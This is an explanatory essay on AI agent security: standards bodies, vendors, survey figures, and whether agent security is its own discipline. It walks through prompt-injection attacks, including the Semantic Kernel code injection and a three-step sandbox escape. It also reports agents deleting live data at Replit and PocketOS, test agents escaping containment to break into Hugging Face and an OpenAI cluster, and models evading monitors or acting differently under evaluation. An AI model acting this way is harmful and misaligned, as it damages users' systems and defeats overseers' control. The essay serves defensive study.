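| Elastic | Security monitoring | An "Agentic SOC" that isolates suspicious agents and reverses their actions |
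| Docusign | Electronic signatures and contract software | Human approval for actions with large consequences |

A SOC, or security operations centre, is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The proposals can still be sound despite the overlap. Mascellino reports that Britain's NCSC, for example, also recommends giving each agent its own identity. Readers can also judge some technical arguments without trusting the company that makes them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that virtual machines isolate agents better than containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Ordinary containers do share it, but it is harder for an outsider to check whether a naming service based on web domains would work better than one based on something else.

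### What is final and what is a draft

In February, the centre launched a programme described in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its three parts are helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols, and researching agent identity and security testing. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, is a partner and pays for work on the security of open-source projects. The programme sets no requirements for companies.

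The control overlays would give companies more specific instructions. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a type of system by selecting controls, changing or adding to them, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue lets each organisation choose how long an account can be inactive before it is disabled. NIST has not yet said what the agent overlays will require, but one could set that period to an hour and apply it to every credential an agent receives.

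NIST proposes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together, because controls on each agent can miss what happens between agents, for example when an injection passes from one CaMeL agent to another inside an ordinary request. American federal agencies already have to use NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the overlays adapt, so an overlay could reach their systems and suppliers more quickly than general advice.

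In October 2026 NIST renamed the project and updated its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page offered an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. It still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases.

The other government documents are further along, but none is binding on private companies:

| Date | Document or programme | Status in autumn 2026 |
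|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | NIST's control overlays for agents | Proposed |
| January 2026 | NIST's request for information | Closed in March; analysis published in May |
| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Continuing programme |
| February 2026 | NCCoE paper on agent identity | Concept paper; project still being defined |
| May 2026 | Five Eyes guidance | Published as advice |
| August 2026 | British NCSC advice | Interim; formal guidance to replace it |
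| October 2026 | American incident practices | Published; voluntary |

Six agencies, two of them American, issued the May guidance, which is not binding. According to CISA, they advise organisations to fit agents into their existing security frameworks and to avoid giving an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Many of NIST's respondents had also recommended using existing frameworks.

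Britain's NCSC helped write that guidance, then published further advice of its own in August, after several incidents in which models did things nobody had sanctioned. It advised organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or harness, to name someone responsible for each agent's operations, and to make sure they can stop an agent immediately. Mascellino reports that the agency is still developing formal guidance to replace this advice. Publishing first as a blog post let the agency respond within weeks, but it gave companies advice they know will change.

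More than 400 people attended NIST's May workshop on AI incidents. A new group of organisations that build and test agents is discussing how to monitor and contain them. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could publish incident accounts that do not come from the companies involved.

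### Start-ups and the companies that buy them

Several of the start-ups that discovered attacks on agents now belong to larger security companies. In June 2025 Snyk bought Invariant Labs, which had demonstrated tool poisoning, and eight months later Snyk published its ToxicSkills study. In September 2025 Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had found EchoLeak, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, known for its prompt injection filter. Palo Alto Networks had announced in April that it would buy Protect AI.

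Investors have also funded narrower products. Vouched, which verifies the identity of agents, raised $17 million in one funding round, according to *AI Identity*. By comparison, the American government's centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One funding round does not show how much is invested across the market, and companies spend money on sales as well as research, but the comparison helps explain why so much of the evidence about agents comes from businesses.

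Some of that evidence is easy to check, because a product's maker can reproduce a flaw that a security company demonstrates. Microsoft and Anthropic both fixed flaws that security companies had reported. Estimates of how common attacks are tend to be harder to check, because they usually rely on data that only the company can see. For instance, Koi's figure of up to 15,000 stolen emails a day depended on its own guesses about how many people used postmark-mcp.

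### The 65% figure

Surveys have the same problem. IT Brew cites the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. The Alliance is a non-profit whose corporate members include security vendors. The same article quotes executives from two vendors, Trellix and DTEX, on what companies should do about the risk.

The figure does not measure the share of all companies that have had a serious incident. Because it counts "at least one" incident, a brief outage has the same weight as the loss of a customer database. IT Brew lists data exposure, operational disruption and financial losses as results of the incidents, but does not make clear whether one of the three was enough for an event to count. Its summary also omits the period the survey covered and the number of respondents.

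Another difficulty is who chooses to answer. Suppose companies that have had an incident are *r* times as likely to take part as those that have not. If a share *s* of respondents report an incident, the true share of companies is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

With *s* at 65%, the true share would be about 48% if affected companies were twice as likely to respond as unaffected ones, and 38% if they were three times as likely. If embarrassment made them half as likely to respond, the true share would be 79%. Companies with poor logs may also have had incidents without noticing them.

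The Alliance's survey figure supports the claim that many companies have had some trouble with agents, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on a product. Nothing here shows that the survey was biased in either direction, but a reader can't judge that from the percentage alone, and a vendor that quotes it has little reason to add the qualifications. A count of incidents reported to a neutral body under one definition would be more useful, but no such count exists for agents.

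### Whether standards are too slow

Soto complained that the government is "barely starting" and asked officials to explain what existing rules mean for agents. NIST's overlays are supposed to do much the same thing. NIST published its plan for them in August 2025, but 14 months later it had not issued an outline of either agent overlay. In that time, Anthropic introduced skills, Vercel opened skills.sh, and one family of malicious copies there passed 1.7 million installs.

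NIST says its approach is to produce voluntary guidelines and let industry lead on standards. Trade groups strongly support this. Cybersecurity Dive quotes TechNet, which represents technology companies, as warning that premature rules could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. The warning has some merit, since a detailed standard from early 2025 would not have covered skills, and many defences that had seemed effective failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

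The argument is much weaker for basic controls. Replit's customers needed a separate test database and PocketOS needed a token that could not delete its storage, neither of which required new research. NIST could recommend such controls for agents now and leave the advice on training and filters for later. Small companies might still need help. ACT, an association of app developers, asked NIST not to assume that everyone has a very large company's resources, because small developers could otherwise be locked out.

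TechNet prefers rules that set a required level of safety and let companies decide how to reach it, and it cites aviation as a model. But aviation authorities can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft fly, so the comparison supports flexible rules better than voluntary ones. The comparison also assumes that someone can measure whether a product is safe enough. Princeton researchers told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Checking the stricter figure would require hundreds of thousands of realistic tasks.

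Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way. The Frontier Model Forum also lists the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's open problems.

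The February initiative promised security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. But the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's safety reports were no longer public. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to change or hold back findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

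The centre still produces guidance, including the October incident practices. But a buyer choosing between two agents needs test results, and the main public sources of these are the developers' own system cards and private testers such as Gray Swan.

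## Is agent security a separate discipline?

In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to handle the security of AI, including agents, within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as "a separate or standalone discipline". But Kim and colleagues call the challenges of securing agents "fundamentally different" from those of traditional software, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a new class of challenges that existing frameworks were not designed to address.

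The answer affects who secures a company's agents and what those people need to know. A team that treats agents as ordinary software may never test them for prompt injection, while a separate agent team may spend all its time on injections and overlook a forgotten access token.

A separate discipline would need problems that existing fields do not solve, methods of its own, and people trained in it.

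### The case for separation

Natural language has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that a model processes a sequence of tokens and cannot mark which ones carry authority. Computer memory once had a similar weakness, and engineers dealt with much of it. A modern processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, but nobody knows how to build the equivalent into a language model.

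Complete separation would also make agents less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. It has changed its task because of something it read, which is also how an injection works. Web browsers face a related problem because they run scripts from other sites. But a browser can identify which site each script came from and confine it, whereas an agent often cannot tell who wrote an instruction and has no dependable way to limit its influence.

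An agent also chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can list in advance which permissions it will need. The developer of a phone app, by contrast, can declare its permissions, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. In another of Christodorescu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The software has to work out the new permissions for each request, while the context may contain text written by strangers.

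Permissions that look harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Suppose one agent can read the payroll and write to a shared folder, and another publishes whatever is in that folder. Neither could publish the payroll alone, but together they can. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss such combinations. It can also miss an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others.

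This difficulty is older than agents. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no general procedure can decide, for every access-control system, whether a permission could leak to someone who should not have it. Agents make the problem more pressing because they can carry out a harmful sequence of actions that nobody programmed.

Some controls designed for people work poorly for AI agents too. Many companies require two employees to approve a large payment. *AI Security Priorities* warns that having one AI agent act and another review the action is less secure than using two people. If both agents run on the same model, one misleading invoice could fool them both.

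The next argument is that written text can be a malicious component, as skills have shown. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, add that a skill does not specify a fixed procedure. The model decides which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions with another model or task. An analyst therefore learns less from running a suspicious skill once than from running a suspicious program once. The nearest precedent is phishing, where text causes harm by persuading a person, and no company has found a complete defence against that either.

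Agents can also cause harm without an attacker, as they did at Replit and PocketOS. This is the weakest argument for a separate discipline, because software errors destroyed data long before agents existed, and engineers responded with backups and test environments. Such accidents do widen the security team's job, because a team that looks only for intruders will not be watching for its own agent's mistakes.

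### The case against

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of principles for designing secure computer systems. These included least privilege and complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every protected object. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies these principles to agents and claims no new ones. Its version of complete mediation checks every step of the agent's loop.

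In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and other security researchers make the fullest case against treating agent security as a separate discipline. They want people to view it as "an instance of computer security" and to treat the model like an untrusted program running on an operating system. The model can request any action, but deterministic controls outside it allow or block each request. Sandboxes, separate databases and CaMeL's interpreter all work this way, and they offer stronger guarantees than training or filters.

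The researchers matched eleven real attacks on agents to the principles they violated. In one, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. An injection could leak a stolen key by putting it in the name of the computer that `ping` looked up. This was an ordinary gap in a list of permitted commands and could be fixed in the usual way.

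All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data must not reach untrusted places. But almost any data theft violates that principle by definition, so this is weak evidence that established methods would have stopped the attacks. Identifying the violated principle after an attack is also easier than applying it in advance.

The list of unsolved problems from Fernandes, Jha and colleagues weakens their own case. Nobody can provably separate instructions from data inside a model, or reliably turn a plain-language request into permissions that software can enforce. Tracking information through a model is also hard. The model mixes everything it reads, so tracking software has to assume that each output depends on every input. After a few steps, every piece of data carries every label, which makes the labels useless for telling data apart. Fernandes and colleagues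 want computer security researchers to solve these problems, but someone who considers agent security a new discipline could put the same problems at its centre.

Pirch and colleagues found both old and new problems when they examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, a mistake that operating systems have long had ways to avoid. All four also put trusted and untrusted text into one context, which is much harder to fix. About six months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 100 CVE entries, five of them critical. The total suggests that OpenClaw had many conventional bugs, though it does not show how much of the risk came from them.

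### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in it, both since fixed, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to take control of the computer running the agent.

To demonstrate one flaw, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city's name. The framework pasted the name into a line of Python and ran it to filter the list of hotels. An injection could make the model supply a "city" that contained code. The framework's developers had anticipated this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but the researchers got around it with terms that were not on the list. The repaired version instead permits only operations known to be safe.

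The other flaw involved a tool that runs code in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud. The framework had a function for copying files from the sandbox to the agent's computer, and a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool the model could call.

1. An injection tells the agent to create a malicious program inside the sandbox, where it can do no harm to the agent's computer.
2. A further instruction tells the agent to copy the program to the folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in.
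3. The program runs at the next sign-in, outside the sandbox.

Microsoft hid the function from the model and added a check on where it could save files.

Both flaws would be familiar to a web developer. Microsoft compares them to flaws in early websites that passed visitors' input directly into database queries or file operations. Both have CVE entries and fixed versions, which required no change to a model.

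A reviewer still had to realise that a stranger could control the city name, even though it came from the model, which could look like a trusted part of the program. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The advice not to trust outside input is decades old, but applying it here requires knowing how agents work.

The repairs also don't prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still make the hotel agent search for the wrong city or misuse its other tools. An ordinary software team could fix both flaws but would need other measures against the prompt injections used to reach those flaws.

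### Five incidents as a test

If agent security is mostly ordinary security, measures that careful organisations used before agents existed should have stopped most of the incidents. The table shows, for five incidents, whether such measures would have stopped them.

| Incident | Established practice | Likely result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Block remote images, and approve no site that forwards requests elsewhere | Limited | Copilot still follows the attacker's email and can mislead the employee |
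| postmark-mcp | Check the publisher and review each update | Prevented | Nothing specific to agents |
| AIR's fake skill | Scan the files and pin the reviewed version | Missed | The instructions arrive later from a web page |
| Replit | Separate the test and live databases | Prevented | The agent can still damage the test copy |
| Hugging Face | Isolate test machines and every service they share | Limited | The agents can look for another gap |

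The Hugging Face entry is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had restricted direct internet connections, but its test runs shared a service for downloading software packages. According to Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, the agents used this service to communicate between runs that should have been separate, and to send requests to the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face and also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Malware analysts have long studied hostile programs on isolated networks, so a suitable practice already existed. But the researchers concede that containment is hard to build when it depends on large shared services, which can leave other ways for agents to escape.

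A rule that blocked unfamiliar websites could have stopped AIR's skill from fetching its instructions. But the linked site appeared to hold the documentation for the tool the user wanted, so the user would have had a reason to allow it.

Established security practice would probably have prevented or limited four of the five incidents, which favours the case against treating agent security as a separate discipline. But five incidents are too few to establish a general rate, and established practice might have failed more often in a set with more attacks through memory or between agents. The two preventable incidents still happened, so people who understand agents may be needed just to notice where an old rule applies.

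### How web and cloud security became specialities

Web application security also began with a known principle in a new setting. Programmers already knew they should check input when Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in 1998. OWASP started in 2001 and published its first Top 10 in 2003. By the middle of 2008, payment card rules required merchants to have their public web applications reviewed or put a specialised firewall in front of them. Ordinary firewalls were not enough because attacks arrived through the same connection as legitimate visits. Companies needed people who could read and test the application itself.

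Cloud security took about as long. Amazon began renting out storage and servers in 2006. The Cloud Security Alliance published its first guidance in 2009 and helped launch a professional certification in 2015. Least privilege still applied, but customers and providers had to work out which of them was responsible for each part of a system.

In both cases, a formal requirement or major qualification took roughly a decade to appear. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, so the fact that agent security's training and job titles are new is weak evidence against calling it a separate discipline. Many of its researchers still come from older fields. Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, for example, describe their background as operating systems, networks, formal methods and adversarial machine learning.

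Agent security has developed some methods of its own. A web tester who finds a working SQL injection can usually repeat it, whereas a tester of agents has to measure how often an attack works and whether the agent can still do its job. Least privilege also needs finer distinctions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at five levels, which for an email assistant would mean asking:

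- whether the model can see the tool for sending mail
- whether the current step requires that tool
- which recipients and attachments the call may include
- how much of the mailbox a search returns to the model
- which of these permissions a sub-agent receives

The same paper finds no agreed way to evaluate such controls. A system that blocks every attack might also refuse legitimate work, slow the agent down or bother the user with constant questions, so a fair test would have to measure these problems too.

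Agent security looks more like a speciality within computer security than a separate discipline. It has difficult problems of its own, but its most reliable defences and many of its experts come from the older field. The Five Eyes advice is compatible with this, because a company can employ agent specialists without giving them separate policies and a separate incident process. NIST's planned overlays would likewise adapt an existing catalogue of controls. One important difference from web security is that prompt injection has no equivalent of parameterised queries, so specialists may have to manage it for much longer than SQL injection.

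### Where agent security meets AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, including harm that results from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their work overlaps with agent security when an agent takes an action it was not instructed to take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents. Under this principle, an agent's permissions should match its current task, and any increase should require explicit authorisation, to limit the damage from "compromised or misbehaving agents".

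The two groups often think about failure rates differently, which is one reason they need each other. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action by mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitoring model stops 99% of these attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the agent completes a forbidden action in one task in a million. But as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that the monitor misses. A safety team that measures only accidental errors would overestimate the protection.

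Security teams can make the opposite mistake of assuming that only outsiders search for weaknesses. If evading a monitor earns a model rewards during reinforcement learning, the model can learn to do it without an attacker's help. Checking the agent's inputs only for injections will not catch this.

Testing has a similar gap. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Security testers normally expect software that passes a test to behave the same way in use, so they need safety researchers' methods for checking whether an agent has recognised the test. The Hugging Face break-in showed that safety researchers also need security engineers to check whether the test environment can contain the agent.

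The agencies recommend a shared method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and refer readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for it. Analysts list the commands that each part of a system can give, then ask when each command would be dangerous. For an agent that pays invoices, a payment is dangerous if the invoice is false or already paid, or if the account number is wrong. The same analysis can then cover a forged email, a misread document and a model that ignores its limits as possible causes of one bad payment.

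Shared incident reports would also help. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on input from 23 experts, suggests recording what an agent read from its memory, which tools it used, and how much autonomy it had and could have had. With these details, security investigators could look for an attacker, and safety researchers could look for the same behaviour in other agents. The experts warned that such reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system.
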